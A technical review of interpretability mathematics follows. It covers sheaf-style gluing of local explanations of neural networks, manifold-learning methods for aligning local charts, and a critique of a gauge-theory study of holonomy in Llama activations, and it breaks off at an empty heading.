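Wang's seminar talk on the same work uses a toy sentiment classifier to compare the sizes of local and global explanations. The classifier keeps a score from 0 to 3. A positive word raises the score by one and a negative word lowers it by one, except at the ends of the scale. The judge reports scores of 0 and 1 as "negative" and scores of 2 and 3 as "positive". According to the talk, two states are enough to explain each of the regions {0, 1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, but a global explanation needs four. Two states are not enough if the explanation must be right over several steps. In the region {0, 1, 2},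 a positive word separates 0 from the other scores, because it takes 0 to 1, which is still "negative", but takes 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, which are both "positive". A negative word followed by a positive one separates 1 from 2, because the score returns to where it began, which the judge reports as "negative" for 1 and "positive" for 2. The region therefore needs three states. Since the judge leaves the inputs unchanged, the original machine with translated outputs is a global explanation with four states.

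Wang compares gluing failure to contextuality in quantum physics, which Abramsky and Brandenburger described with sheaves in 2011. Physicists can perform certain sets of measurements together, and the results agree wherever two sets share a measurement, yet no single assignment of results to all the measurements reproduces the data. The analogy is weaker than it looks because in physics the experiment fixes the local data, whereas in the four-state machine the researcher chose M₁. Another choice that the definition allows does extend to the whole machine.

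### Explanations with a single state

Another result in the paper concerns explanations with only one state, so it does not depend on arrival states. Such an explanation is a function g from translated inputs to translated outputs. In each region, g needs to be defined only for the translated inputs that occur there, which corresponds to the last row of the table.

Two local functions are compatible if they agree on every input in the overlap. They may still not combine, because an input in one region and an input in the other can have the same translation without either lying in the overlap. Each function can then be right in its own region while the two assign different outputs to that translation.

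Wang's theorem describes when continuity guarantees that compatible explanations combine. A fibre of the judge is the set of all inputs with one particular translation. If a fibre is connected, meaning it is all in one piece, the output can't change along it, because each region allows only one output per translation and neighbouring regions must agree where they overlap. If a fibre is in two pieces, the output may differ between them, although nearby fibres can still force the pieces to agree.

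Wang illustrates this with a square whose centre, (0, 0), has been removed, and a judge that returns only the horizontal position x. The fibre at x = 0 is a vertical line with a gap, so it has an upper and a lower piece. At every other x the fibre is a complete line, and the output must be the same at the top and bottom. By continuity, the outputs on the two pieces at x = 0 must also be equal. Local explanations therefore glue, although one fibre is disconnected.

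If we now remove a disc of radius 1 from the centre of a larger square, every fibre with x between −1 and 1 has two pieces, and no unbroken fibre lies near x = 0 to connect them. Wang calls such a fibre "robustly disconnected", meaning that two disjoint open sets together contain it and all sufficiently close fibres, and each set contains part of the original fibre.

Gluing can now fail. Suppose the network outputs 1 − 2|x| above the hole, for x between −1/2 and 1/2, and 0 everywhere else. One region leaves out the strip above the hole with |x| ≤ 1/2, and the other leaves out the strip below it. The function g₁(x) = 0 explains the first region. The second is explained by g₂(x), which equals 1 − 2|x| for |x| ≤ 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. The regions overlap only where |x| > 1/2, and both functions are 0 there, but they differ at x = 0, where g₁ is 0 and g₂ is 1. No function of x alone can explain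 the whole network, because at x = 0 the network outputs 1 above the hole and 0 below it.

This is a gluing failure, and no global explanation exists for this judge. The remedy is to change the judge so that it also reports whether an input lies above or below the hole. A researcher who compared g₁ and g₂ only on inputs that lie in both regions would miss the conflict, but could easily find it by evaluating both functions at x = 0.

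The theorem assumes that all the functions are continuous, that the input space is compact (closed and bounded, for ordinary shapes) and that the translated outputs form a connected set with at least two values. Then gluing holds for every network on the input space exactly when the judge has no robustly disconnected fibre. The square with a missing point is not compact, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the continuity argument works without compactness. When the judge does have a robustly disconnected fibre, Wang's proof constructs one network on which gluing fails, but gluing may still hold for many other networks with the same judge.

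The theorem guarantees little for text, because a finite collection of texts has no continuous paths from one text to another. As soon as the judge gives two texts the same translation, the set of texts with that translation (its fibre) is robustly disconnected. The guarantee is useful only for inputs that vary continuously, such as activations, and even then a researcher would have to know the shape of the fibres.

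### Explanations within a tolerance

Real probes make errors, so Wang also considers explanations that may differ from the network's translated output by up to ε on each input. These again have a single state. Suppose three inputs have the same translation, and the network's outputs for them are the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2:

f(a) = (0, 0), f(b) = (2, 0), f(c) = (1, √3)

Each input is its own region. The inputs look identical after translation, so a joint explanation must give them all the same prediction.

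The best prediction for a and b is their midpoint, (1, 0), at distance 1 from both outputs. The other pairs also have midpoints at distance 1. The best prediction for all three is the centre of the triangle, (1, 1/√3), at distance 2/√3, or about 1.155, from each corner. So for any tolerance of at least 1 and less than 2/√3, such as 1.1, every pair of regions has a joint explanation, but the three together have none.

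The number of regions we must check together depends on the dimension of the prediction space. For one region and one translated input, the acceptable predictions form a convex set, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A joint explanation exists if the sets for all the regions have a point in common. On a line, convex sets are intervals, and pairwise checks suffice for closed intervals. If every two intervals overlap, the largest left endpoint cannot lie to the right of any right endpoint, so it belongs to all the intervals. In a plane, pairwise checks are not enough, as the triangle shows. Helly's theorem, from 1923, gives the general rule that if every d + 1 convex sets in a finite family in d dimensions have a common point, the whole family does.

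| Output | Regions to check together |
|---|---|
| one exact class label | 2 |
| probabilities for k classes | k |
| d real numbers | d + 1 |

Probabilities for k classes require checking groups of k regions rather than k + 1, because they sum to 1 and so have only k − 1 dimensions. With 20 regions and five classes, a researcher would have to check 15,504 groups of five, compared with 190 pairs. The researcher could avoid checking groups by pooling the outputs for each translated input and finding the smallest ball that contains them. A joint explanation then exists if no ball has a radius above ε. For probabilities, the centre must also be a valid set of probabilities, and the centre of the smallest ball always is. Group size therefore matters mainly if researchers can compare only a few explanations at a time.

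The result is about whether a common explanation exists, which is a different question from whether compatible explanations glue together. In this part of the paper, each approximate explanation is a function defined on all translated inputs, even those that do not occur in its region. Compatible explanations are therefore the same function, so they glue automatically. In the triangle, each pair has a joint explanation, but the three pairs need different ones. For a tolerance of exactly 1, the only possible joint explanations are the three midpoints.

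Wang adds that the common explanation may not be continuous. Helly's theorem gives an acceptable prediction for each translated input separately, so the predictions may jump between neighbouring inputs.

The bound also applies to the worst error on any input, whereas researchers usually score probes by their average error. Suppose input a makes up 90% of the data in the triangle example, and b and c make up 5% each. A probe that always predicts f(a) is wrong by 2 on every b and c, but its average error is 0.2, which is within a tolerance of 1.1.

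Pairwise checks are enough for class labels that must match exactly, but here too they can fail when errors are averaged. Suppose three equally large regions agree on 90% of their inputs, and the remaining 10% have the same translation but a different correct label in each region. A joint classifier for two regions can be right about only one of them on those inputs, so its lowest possible error rate is 5%. For all three regions, the lowest possible rate is about 6.7%. With a limit of 6%, every pair passes but the three together fail.

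### Later work

The paper has changed little in public since March. ACT 2026's *Accepted papers and talks* (2026), the programme of an applied category theory conference held in Tallinn in July, lists it with essentially the same abstract. wal.sh's summary of the programme, *ACT 2026* (2026), lists it as a talk, not as one of the twelve proceedings papers. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) still describes it as a preprint and lists no sequel on gluing.

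*SEAM* (August 2026), a paper on scientific machine learning, takes a more computational approach. It divides a domain into regions and represents each local explanation as a vector. To measure how much two neighbouring explanations disagree, it restricts their vectors to the overlap and subtracts one from the other. Wang's explanations have no such measure. The method then looks for the smallest permitted correction to the local explanations that removes the disagreement.

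This disagreement is a coboundary by construction, because it consists of differences between descriptions that already exist in each region. Its class in H¹ is therefore zero, and unrestricted corrections could always remove it, since they could set every vector to zero. An obstruction can appear only when the permitted corrections are too limited, so *SEAM* defines a separate quantity for the disagreement that those corrections cannot remove.

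Wang's framework also covers only one way of dividing up a network. Its regions are sets of states, inputs and outputs, as when researchers fit separate probes to different kinds of data. Wang notes that dividing the network into components, as circuit research does, or dividing activation space into features would require different constructions. The open questions in Wang's seminar talk include whether gluing fails in trained transformers, and how often.

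## How does manifold learning join local charts, and do activations suit it?

Wang's theorems address whether explanations can combine but give no method for combining them. Manifold learning, a branch of machine learning, has had algorithms for a similar task since the early 2000s. They assume that data points with many coordinates, such as the pixel values of photographs of one person's face, lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. For the faces, these dimensions might be pose and expression. Mathematicians call such a surface, which looks flat up close, a manifold. The algorithms fit a flat chart to each small patch and join the charts into one coordinate system.

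### Fitting the charts

The simplest way to fit a chart is local principal component analysis (PCA). We take a point and its nearest neighbours, subtract their mean, and find the d perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Each point's components along these directions are its local coordinates, z.

A mixture of factor analysers fits all the patches at once. It assumes that each data point x comes from one of several patches, and that patch i produces

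x = μᵢ + Λᵢz + noise

where μᵢ is the centre of the patch, z contains d normally distributed coordinates and the columns of Λᵢ are the patch's axes. The fit also gives the probability wₙᵢ that data point n came from patch i. A point between two patches has a substantial weight in both, and such points make up the overlap.

Neither method produces coordinates that match from one chart to the next. Roweis, Saul and Hinton, in *Global Coordination of Local Linear Models* (2001), point out that we can rotate or reflect the axes of any chart without changing how well the mixture fits the data. A coordinate that increases from left to right in one chart may therefore increase from right to left in its neighbour.

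### Joining them

To join the charts, we choose a matrix Aᵢ and a vector bᵢ for each one. Chart i then proposes the global position Aᵢzₙᵢ + bᵢ for point n. Charts that share a point should propose the same position for it, so we minimise

Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ ‖yₙ − (Aᵢzₙᵢ + bᵢ)‖²

where yₙ is the weighted average of the proposals for point n. Setting every Aᵢ and bᵢ to zero would give a perfect but useless score, with all the points in one place. We therefore also require the positions to have mean zero, and each global coordinate to have variance one and no correlation with the others.

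Verbeek, Roweis and Vlassis, in *Non-linear CCA and PCA by Alignment of Local Models*, show that this is an eigenvector problem. The proposals depend linearly on the unknown numbers in Aᵢ and bᵢ. If a vector v lists the unknowns for one global coordinate, the disagreement is therefore vᵀPv and the mean square of the positions is vᵀQv, where the data determine the matrices P and Q. Minimising the first while holding the second at one leads to

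Pv = λQv

and λ is the disagreement that remains. The smallest λ is always zero, and its eigenvector gives every point the same position. We discard it and use the next d eigenvectors as the d global coordinates. A standard solver finds them without any risk of stopping at a merely local optimum.

A small case can be done by hand. Four points p, q, r and s lie at equal distances along a curve. Chart 1 contains p, q and r, with coordinates −1, 0 and 1. Chart 2 contains q, r and s, but its axis happens to point the other way, so the coordinates are 1, 0 and −1. The charts agree on q and r if

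b₁ = A₂ + b₂

A₁ + b₁ = b₂

Together these give A₂ = −A₁, which reverses the second chart. With A₁ = 1 and b₁ = 0, the four points lie at −1, 0, 1 and 2. After we shift and rescale them to mean zero and variance one, they lie at −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Local tangent space alignment, which Zhang and Zha, in *Principal Manifolds and Nonlinear Dimension Reduction via Local Tangent Space Alignment*, introduced, treats the positions themselves as the unknowns. For each chart, it finds the matrix and vector that best predict the positions from the local coordinates, and it adds up the remaining squared errors. In a chart with coordinates −1, 0 and 1, the prediction is exact if the middle point lies halfway between the other two. The total error for the four points is

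[(y_p − 2y_q + y_r)² + (y_q − 2y_r + y_s)²] / 6

The matrix of this expression has eigenvalues 0, 0, 1/3 and 5/3. One zero eigenvalue corresponds to the useless solution and the other to (−3, −1, 1, 3), which gives the same positions as before. Because of the gap between 0 and 1/3, small errors in the local coordinates cannot make another arrangement fit equally well.

The early methods differ mainly in when they join the charts. Roweis and colleagues fitted and joined them together, by adding a penalty for disagreement to the training objective. Their algorithm could get stuck in poor solutions, so they needed another manifold-learning method to find a good starting point. Teh and Roweis, in *Automatic Alignment of Local Representations* (2002), join the charts after training. They use a different objective, which preserves the weights that express each data point as an average of its neighbours,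 but it also leads to an eigenvector problem. The size of this problem depends on the charts, not the number of data points. For 6,000 images of the digit 8, with 50 charts of six coordinates each, the matrices have only 350 rows.

### Where joining fails

Now suppose the curve has five points, with p, q and r in one chart and r, s and t in the other. The positions (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) give zero error, but so do (2, 1, 0, 1, 2), which fold the curve at r and put p and t in the same place. One shared point fixes where the second chart begins but not its direction or scale, so the solver may return any mixture of the two arrangements. The charts here allow too many global accounts, and more shared points would fix this.

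Zha and Zhang, in *Spectral Properties of the Alignment Matrices in Manifold Learning*, demonstrate the problem with 100 points on a spiral, divided into 19 charts. When neighbouring charts share two points, the two smallest eigenvalues are around 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding error, and the third is about 10⁻⁵. The method then recovers the order and spacing of the points. Removing one shared point at each of two junctions leaves four eigenvalues around 10⁻¹⁶ and makes the recovered positions wrong. Zha and Zhang also prove that the gap in the eigenvalues is proportional to the square of the size of the overlap, so small overlaps leave little protection against noise. To be joined in d dimensions, two charts on their own need at least d + 1 shared points that do not all lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension.

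Noise can also orient a chart in the wrong direction. Roweis and colleagues show a curve on which one local model lies across the curve instead of along it. Rotating or shifting that chart afterwards cannot fix this, because its coordinate does not record how far along the curve a point lies. Fitting the charts and joining them at the same time reduces this danger, because neighbouring charts help correct the misaligned one.

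Larger charts average out more noise, but they cover more of the curvature. In *Charting a manifold*, Brand (2003) looks for a size that balances these effects by counting the points within a distance r of a given point. On a d-dimensional surface, the count grows as rᵈ, but only at scales where the surface looks flat. For a noisy, curved sheet in three-dimensional space, neighbourhoods of about ten points gave the correct dimension, two. Smaller neighbourhoods looked three-dimensional because of the noise, and larger ones seemed to have more than two dimensions because of the curvature. In another test, Brand flattened a fishbowl-shaped surface with 500 charts, but with fewer charts the result folded over itself.

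On a closed surface, joining fails even with perfect charts. Place the seven weekdays at equal distances on a circle, and let each chart contain three neighbouring days. Local PCA gives the three days equally spaced coordinates, so we can use the same error formula as before. Apart from the zero for the useless solution, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.09, and it occurs twice. Its eigenvectors are the cosine and the sine of the angle around the circle. If we ask for one global coordinate and take the cosine, we get:

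| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

The algorithm has flattened the circle, so that Tuesday coincides with Sunday and Thursday with Friday. The only sign of this is a disagreement of 0.09 instead of zero, which a researcher could mistake for noise. Two global coordinates, cosine and sine, recover the circle. Teh and Roweis found the same with a closed curve tied in a knot, as did Brand. One-coordinate charts joined into a ring in the plane, and Brand obtained a single coordinate only after removing some points to cut the knot open.

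### Testing for orientation

Some closed surfaces have a further defect that we can detect before joining anything. In 2011, Amit Singer and Hau-Tieng Wu proposed a test that tries to give each chart a sign. For every pair of neighbouring charts i and j, it finds the orthogonal matrix that best converts the axes of j into those of i, and records its determinant, zᵢⱼ, which is 1 or −1. The surface has a consistent orientation if there are signs sᵢ such that

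sᵢsⱼ = zᵢⱼ

for every pair of neighbours. This is the same condition as for the arrows on the Möbius strip, with sᵢ = −1 meaning that we reverse chart i.

In noisy data a few of the zᵢⱼ may be wrong, so the test uses an eigenvector instead of following the signs from chart to chart. The matrix M has entries zᵢⱼ divided by the number of neighbours of chart i. If consistent signs sᵢ exist, multiplying row i of M by the list of signs gives the average of zᵢⱼsⱼ over the neighbours of chart i. Each of these products equals sᵢ, so the list of signs is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 1. If the charts form a connected network and no consistent signs exist, every eigenvalue is less than 1.

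For the Möbius strip in three pieces, the largest eigenvalue is 1/2, but it approaches 1, the value for consistent signs, as the charts become smaller. On a ring of 30 charts with one reversal, it is cos 6°, or about 0.995, which is hard to distinguish from 1 in noisy data. The eigenvector is more informative, because its entries all have the same size if the signs are consistent but fall towards zero somewhere on the reversed ring.

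A surface can pass the test even if it cannot be flattened. A sphere passes, for example, but laying it flat would tear or fold it.

Small patches of photographs provide a real example of a surface that fails. In 2008, Gunnar Carlsson and colleagues reported that high-contrast patches of three by three pixels, taken from natural scenes, lie near a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no consistent orientation. A simple model explains why. Let u be the position across the patch in some direction, and let the brightness be

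c u² + e u, with c² + e² = 1

The first term produces a stripe and the second a gradient from dark to light. Turning the direction by 180° replaces u with −u, which leaves the stripe unchanged and reverses the gradient. The direction u with the mixture (c, e) therefore describes the same patch as the direction −u with the mixture (c, −e). After half a turn, we return to the same patches with one of the two local axes reversed.

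### Keeping the atlas

A Klein bottle is two-dimensional, but it needs a flat space of at least four dimensions to avoid crossing itself. A method can instead keep the charts separate and store the transition maps between them. *Atlas-based Manifold Representations for Interpretable Riemannian Machine Learning* (Robinett, Madejski and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Atlas-Learn. Atlas-Learn divides the data into clusters, fits a plane to each by local PCA, and adds a quadratic function that describes how the surface bends away from the plane. To move a point from one chart to another, it projects the point's position on the first plane onto the second.

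Robinett and colleagues tested the method on points from an idealised Klein bottle of image patches, not on photographs. They compared it with Isomap, UMAP and other methods that produce a single set of coordinates, giving each method two dimensions. The atlas preserved distances along the surface better than the others and recovered its holes and loops almost perfectly. A single coordinate system for a Klein bottle needs more than two dimensions, so this comparison favours the atlas, but they report that it kept its advantage when the other methods had more. With an atlas of 64 charts, they also traced a boundary between convex and concave patches that stayed on the surface.

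The transition maps are only approximate. Suppose we use Atlas-Learn's projection rule to carry a small arrow around a circle covered by seven charts. The arrow's length should stay the same, but neighbouring planes meet at 51.4°, so each step multiplies it by cos 51.4°, or 0.62. After a full circuit, only 4% of the length remains, compared with 75% for 70 charts and 97% for 700. Measuring holonomy with such maps requires first replacing each one with the nearest orthogonal matrix, or the shrinkage will look like a property of the data. Robinett and colleagues acknowledge that errors can accumulate over many transitions and that they have not yet evaluated this rigorously.

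In *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection*, Coomans, Nimier-David and colleagues (2026) build each chart from its own neural encoder and decoder, which convert images into local coordinates and back. During training, an image goes mainly to the charts whose encoders place it near the centre of their coordinate space. To move from chart a to chart b, the method decodes the coordinates with a and encodes the resulting image with b. After training, it looks for overlaps where an image belongs equally to both charts.

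The table compares an atlas of ten charts with a single autoencoder that has the same number of parameters. The scores measure how much a set of generated or reconstructed images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Images | New images: single | New images: atlas | Reconstructions: single | Reconstructions: atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19.84 | 13.74 | 16.81 | 18.25 |
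| Clothing | 83.27 | 37.73 | 31.27 | 32.83 |
| Faces | 30.43 | 27.84 | 16.66 | 17.24 |

The atlas generates better new images but reconstructs existing ones slightly worse, probably because each of its decoders is smaller. Separate charts may not account for all of the improvement. An autoencoder with one coordinate space divided into clusters scored 14.95, 45.07 and 28.01 for new images, and on faces its score differs from the atlas's by less than scores vary between training runs.

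An atlas with good transition maps is a global account, but a weaker one than a dictionary. A researcher can use it to translate a description from one region to the next, but "coordinate 3" may not mean the same thing everywhere. Atlas-Learn computes each transition map from two charts, and Coomans and colleagues fit each overlap using only the two charts involved, so neither method checks that the transitions are consistent around loops.

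### Circles and spheres in activation space

Language models contain curved shapes that charts describe well. Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, and answer questions such as which day comes five days after Friday by rotating the circle.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, report a two-dimensional case. They gave seven open models 25 incomplete sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and inserted the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They then reduced the activations at the last token to their eight main directions of variation and fitted a linear map from these to positions on a sphere. They tested the map on each object with that object left out of the fit. In six of the models, the map accounted for 65–85% of the variance in position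 at the best layers, with a median error of 12° to 21°. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, even though it could place over 70% of the objects to within 1° when asked for their coordinates.

A flat star chart would have a coordinate that jumps where the chart's left and right edges meet. Berdnikov and Liokumovich looked for such a coordinate in the eight directions and found no sign of it, which is evidence for a sphere rather than a flat chart. They did not test whether the models use the sphere to answer questions.

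Charting the sphere without knowing the answer in advance would be difficult. If 188 objects were spread evenly over the sky, a chart of ten would have a radius of about 27°. The median errors are roughly half to three-quarters of that, although some of the error may come from the linear map rather than the activations. Brand's method needs a scale larger than the noise but small enough for the surface to look flat, and such a scale may not exist here.

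The sphere also depends on the prompts. When the prompts were about other properties, such as an object's age or temperature, the signal almost disappeared from the eight main directions and was weak even in the top 32. Charts fitted to one set of prompts may therefore describe a shape that is barely present under another.

### Activations in general text

The methods in this section also assume that the data lie near a manifold. Most require the manifold to have the same number of dimensions everywhere, and Robinett and colleagues call this a weakness of their atlas. Verbeek and colleagues allow charts with different numbers of coordinates, but that alone does not solve the problem.

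*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis implies that activations do not form a manifold. Suppose a network has four features with directions at right angles, and at most two are active at once, in any positive amounts. The activations then fill six quarter-planes, one for each pair of features. Each feature belongs to three pairs, so three quarter-planes share an edge along its direction, like pages at the spine of a book. No flat chart describes the activations near that edge. Mathematicians call this a stratified space, meaning one made of pieces with different dimensions (here the quarter-planes, their edges and the origin).

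Joining the charts fails here, even with more data, because two pages share only the spine. Their shared points all lie on one line, which does not determine how to place a second two-dimensional chart relative to the first. The alignment problem would have extra solutions, including ones that fold one page onto another.

An atlas would also need a separate chart for each combination of active features. With 1,000 features, of which three are active at a time, that is about 166 million charts. A dictionary describes all of these combinations with 1,000 directions, and each direction keeps its meaning across combinations. An atlas would therefore be a poor substitute for a dictionary if activations were purely sparse sums. Charts are more useful where features are curved, as with weekdays and stars.

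Robinson and colleagues reported in 2024 that the token space of language models (the vectors that represent single tokens at the input) is stratified. Activations in later layers may have a different shape, because they also depend on the surrounding text.

Mackey and colleagues tested local PCA on a mixture of flat and curved features. They trained a small network with a 16-dimensional activation space to do two tasks at once, adding numbers modulo 53 and reproducing a sparse list of eight numbers. The network used two circles for the addition and nearly flat directions for the list. Local PCA on the activations gave only a noisy estimate of the local directions, because a point's nearest neighbours often came from other pieces of the space. A second method found the directions almost perfectly by using the network's derivatives to calculate how small changes to the input tokens move the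 activation.

Mackey and colleagues then used the local directions to separate the two kinds of feature. Increasing the strength of a linear feature moves an activation along the line from the origin, so the activation lies within its own local directions. On a circle centred at the origin, the activation is perpendicular to the direction of movement. When the researchers kept only the part of each activation within its local directions, the network still reproduced the list but did no better than chance at the addition. Keeping only the perpendicular part preserved the addition but made the network much worse at reproducing the list.

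The separation was repeated on three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using a tool that translates activations into likely output words. For Qwen-2.5, the part within the local directions gave readouts as good as or better than the full activation on all six sets of test prompts. The other two models differed from this on arithmetic prompts. In OLMo-2, the perpendicular part gave better readouts than the full activation, and in LLaMA-3.2, each part alone gave worse readouts than the full activation. This suggests that activations contain both linear and curved features, in proportions that vary with the model and the task. The separation is only approximate, since a curved feature can lie partly within its own local directions.

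Both ways of finding local directions have drawbacks for charting a large model. Local PCA uses activations that actually occur, which matters for shapes that appear only in the middle layers, such as the weekday circle. But in high dimensions it needs a prohibitively large collection of text. The derivative method does not need this collection, but it describes how an activation would respond to hypothetical changes in the input, some of which may not correspond to any real text.

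## What happens when a language model's activations are charted region by region?

Researchers can also use charts to test whether a single description of a layer is possible. In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (March 2026), Javidnia divides a language model's activations into regions, fits a chart to each and measures how badly neighbouring charts match. Javidnia argues that there may be no single dictionary that works for a layer in every context, and that researchers should build an atlas of local descriptions instead. "Gauge" is the physics term for the free choice of axes in each chart.

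### Building the charts

Javidnia ran encyclopaedia articles, web pages and computer code through Llama 3.2 3B, a model that Meta released in 2024. About 200,000 activations from layer 16, where activation space has 3,072 dimensions, went into a clustering algorithm that sorted them into 128 clusters. Each cluster is a region. Local PCA then gives each cluster u its own 32 perpendicular axes, which form the columns of a matrix B_u, and the chart coordinates of an activation x are

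z_u = B_uᵀx

Each cluster is linked to the six clusters with the nearest centres. The overlap of u and v consists of the activations whose two nearest centres are those of u and v, and Javidnia drops links with fewer than 256 such activations. On each remaining overlap, a regression finds the matrix T that best predicts one chart's coordinates from the other's:

z_v ≈ T z_u

The transition map from u to v is Q, the orthogonal matrix nearest to T. Javidnia compares Q with P, the orthogonal matrix nearest to B_vᵀB_u. The entries of B_vᵀB_u are the dot products between the two sets of axes, so P depends only on how the axes lie in activation space, while Q depends on the activations near the boundary.

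The largest connected network contains only 90 of the 128 charts, joined by 173 links. Javidnia measures holonomy only on loops in this network, so the measurements exclude the other 38 charts. The overlap rule also assigns each activation to at most one pair of clusters, so no three regions share any data. We therefore cannot check whether the transition maps are consistent where three regions meet.

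### Jamming, shearing and holonomy

Jamming describes crowding inside one region. To measure it, Javidnia fits a separate sparse dictionary of 256 latents to the cluster and calculates how a small change in each latent value would change the model's prediction error. If the vector s lists these slopes for one activation, G is the average of ssᵀ over the cluster. The jamming score is

J = k_active / R_eff

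k_active = average of (Σᵢ|zᵢ|)² / Σᵢzᵢ²

R_eff = (tr G)² / tr(G²)

where the zᵢ are now latent values and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If n latents are active with equal values, k_active is n. If the prediction is equally sensitive to changes in n perpendicular directions and to no others, R_eff is n. A high score means that more latents are active than there are directions that matter for the output.

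Shearing measures the disagreement between Q and P on one link, with k = 32 axes per chart:

D_shear = ‖Q − P‖ / (2√k)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For holonomy, Javidnia forms the matrix g = PᵀQ on each link, which is the identity if Q and P agree. Multiplying these matrices around a loop gives H, and the score is

D_hol = ‖H − I‖ / √(2k)

Javidnia repeated the measurements at other layers and in two other small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The last row of the table comes from a control that replaces each cluster's PCA axes with random perpendicular ones.

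| Activations | Median shearing | Mean holonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 4 | 0.262 | 0.668 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.214 | 0.578 |
| Llama, layer 12 | 0.162 | 0.430 |
| Llama, layer 16 | 0.206 | 0.554 |
| Llama, layer 20 | 0.208 | 0.607 |
| Llama, layer 24 | 0.225 | 0.588 |
| Qwen, layer 16 | 0.239 | 0.690 |
| Gemma, layer 16 | 0.173 | 0.546 |
| Llama, layer 16, random axes | 0.644 | 1.002 |

If Q and P differed by the same angle in every direction, a shearing score of 0.206 would correspond to a turn of about 24°.

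The scores are repeatable. Mean holonomy at layer 16 stayed between 0.537 and 0.582 when Javidnia changed the number of clusters, axes or neighbours. One shearing score is unexplained. Javidnia tested the effect of resampling on a link that scores about 0.70, although the highest score listed for any link in the same model is 0.374.

The jamming results differ between models. At layer 16 of Llama, the jamming score had a correlation of 0.634 with interference, which Javidnia measures by the overlap between latent directions, weighted by their joint effect on the output. The correlation was 0.026 in Qwen and −0.080 in Gemma, and even within Llama it fell to 0.073 at layer 24.

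Javidnia also derives a minimum amount of interference. If k directions of length one lie in a space of r dimensions, the sum of their squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct directions is at least k²/r − k. For three directions in a plane, the minimum is 1.5, which they reach when they are 120° apart. The minimum was positive in 35 of the 40 clusters examined in Llama, and no cluster fell below its minimum, as the theorem guarantees. Jamming concerns a single region, so it doesn't directly affect whether regions can join.

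### An identity that always holds

A "spanning tree" of 89 of the 173 links connects the 90 charts without any loops. We can choose the axes so that the matrix on every tree link becomes the identity. Each of the remaining 84 links, or "chords", closes one loop, and by the theorem the matrix on the chord then equals the holonomy of its loop. In Llama the two differed by less than one part in a million. Javidnia presents this agreement as confirmation of the theory in a real language model.

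The theorem holds for any orthogonal matrices. Its rule for changing axes can turn all but one of the matrices in a loop into the identity, which leaves all of the holonomy in the remaining one. Similarly, moving the zeros in the week example could put the whole 360° into one overlap. The Llama results match the theorem, which shows that the code multiplies matrices correctly, and the results with random axes match it too.

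### What score should we expect?

For any orthogonal matrix H of size k,

‖H − I‖² = 2k − 2 tr H

If H is random, tr H is zero on average, so D_hol is about 1. The maximum score is √2, reached when H = −I, although Javidnia states that the score lies between 0 and 1. One loop in the run with random axes scored 1.045. The chance value for shearing is about 0.71.

The random-axes control therefore shows that the PCA charts of neighbouring clusters agree better than chance. Almost any data would pass this test, because neighbouring clusters usually share much of their structure, while two random sets of 32 axes in 3,072 dimensions share almost none. To treat 0.554 as evidence against a global dictionary, we would also need a control showing what activations score when one dictionary does describe them all, which Javidnia does not have.

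Much of the holonomy may simply be accumulated shearing. Because ‖Q − P‖ equals ‖PᵀQ − I‖, shearing measures the size of a single factor in the loop product, and holonomy measures the size of the whole product. The formula above gives

tr g / k = 1 − 2 D_shear²

tr H / k = 1 − D_hol²

If the factors turn in unrelated directions, the average value of tr H / k is the product of the values for the separate links. A loop of n links with equal shearing should then satisfy, approximately,

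1 − D_hol² = (1 − 2 D_shear²)ⁿ

For a shearing score of 0.206 and a loop of four links, the formula predicts a holonomy of 0.547, and Javidnia measured 0.554. The other rows for real charts fit the formula if their loops have between 3.8 and 5.7 links, which is plausible in a network of this size. The calculation is rough because it applies a median to every link and assumes all loops are the same length. But it accounts for the low point at layer 12, where both scores fall together, without assuming any twist in the activations beyond the mismatch on single links.

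### How one dictionary can produce shearing

We can work out when Q and P differ. Split an activation into the part that lies within chart u and a remainder r at right angles to the chart's axes:

x = B_u z_u + r

The coordinates in chart v are then

z_v = B_vᵀB_u z_u + B_vᵀr

The regression predicts z_v from z_u. If r is uncorrelated with z_u, the last term only adds noise, and T equals B_vᵀB_u apart from the regression's small penalty. Otherwise the regression uses z_u to predict part of r as well:

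T = B_vᵀB_u + B_vᵀCΣ⁻¹

where C is the average of r z_uᵀ on the overlap and Σ is the average of z_u z_uᵀ. PCA makes the remainder uncorrelated with the coordinates over cluster u as a whole. The overlap, however, contains only points near the boundary, and some of them belong to v, so a correlation there is to be expected.

Such correlations can arise when a single dictionary describes everything. Suppose a model has three features at right angles, with strengths a, b and c measured from their averages. In cluster u the third feature varies little, so the chart records (a, b). In cluster v the second and third features rise and fall together, and the chart records a and the combination 0.5b + 0.87c. The dot products between the two sets of axes are

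B_vᵀB_u = [1, 0; 0, 0.5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The nearest orthogonal matrix, P, is the identity. Now suppose that near the boundary the third feature accompanies the first, so that c = a. The second coordinate in v becomes 0.87a + 0.5b, and the regression finds

T = [1, 0; 0.87, 0.5]

The nearest orthogonal matrix, Q, is a rotation by 30°. The shearing score is sin 15°, or 0.26, which is higher than the median in Llama's layer 16. Yet three latents, one per feature, describe both clusters perfectly. The score reflects a change in which features occur together, and text about different subjects will often differ in this way.

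Javidnia proves that high shearing implies a large average difference between Qz_u and Pz_u. This holds in the example too, but the difference is only between two ways of relating the charts. Javidnia acknowledges that any conclusion about mismatch depends on the choice of P.

### Arbitrary signs

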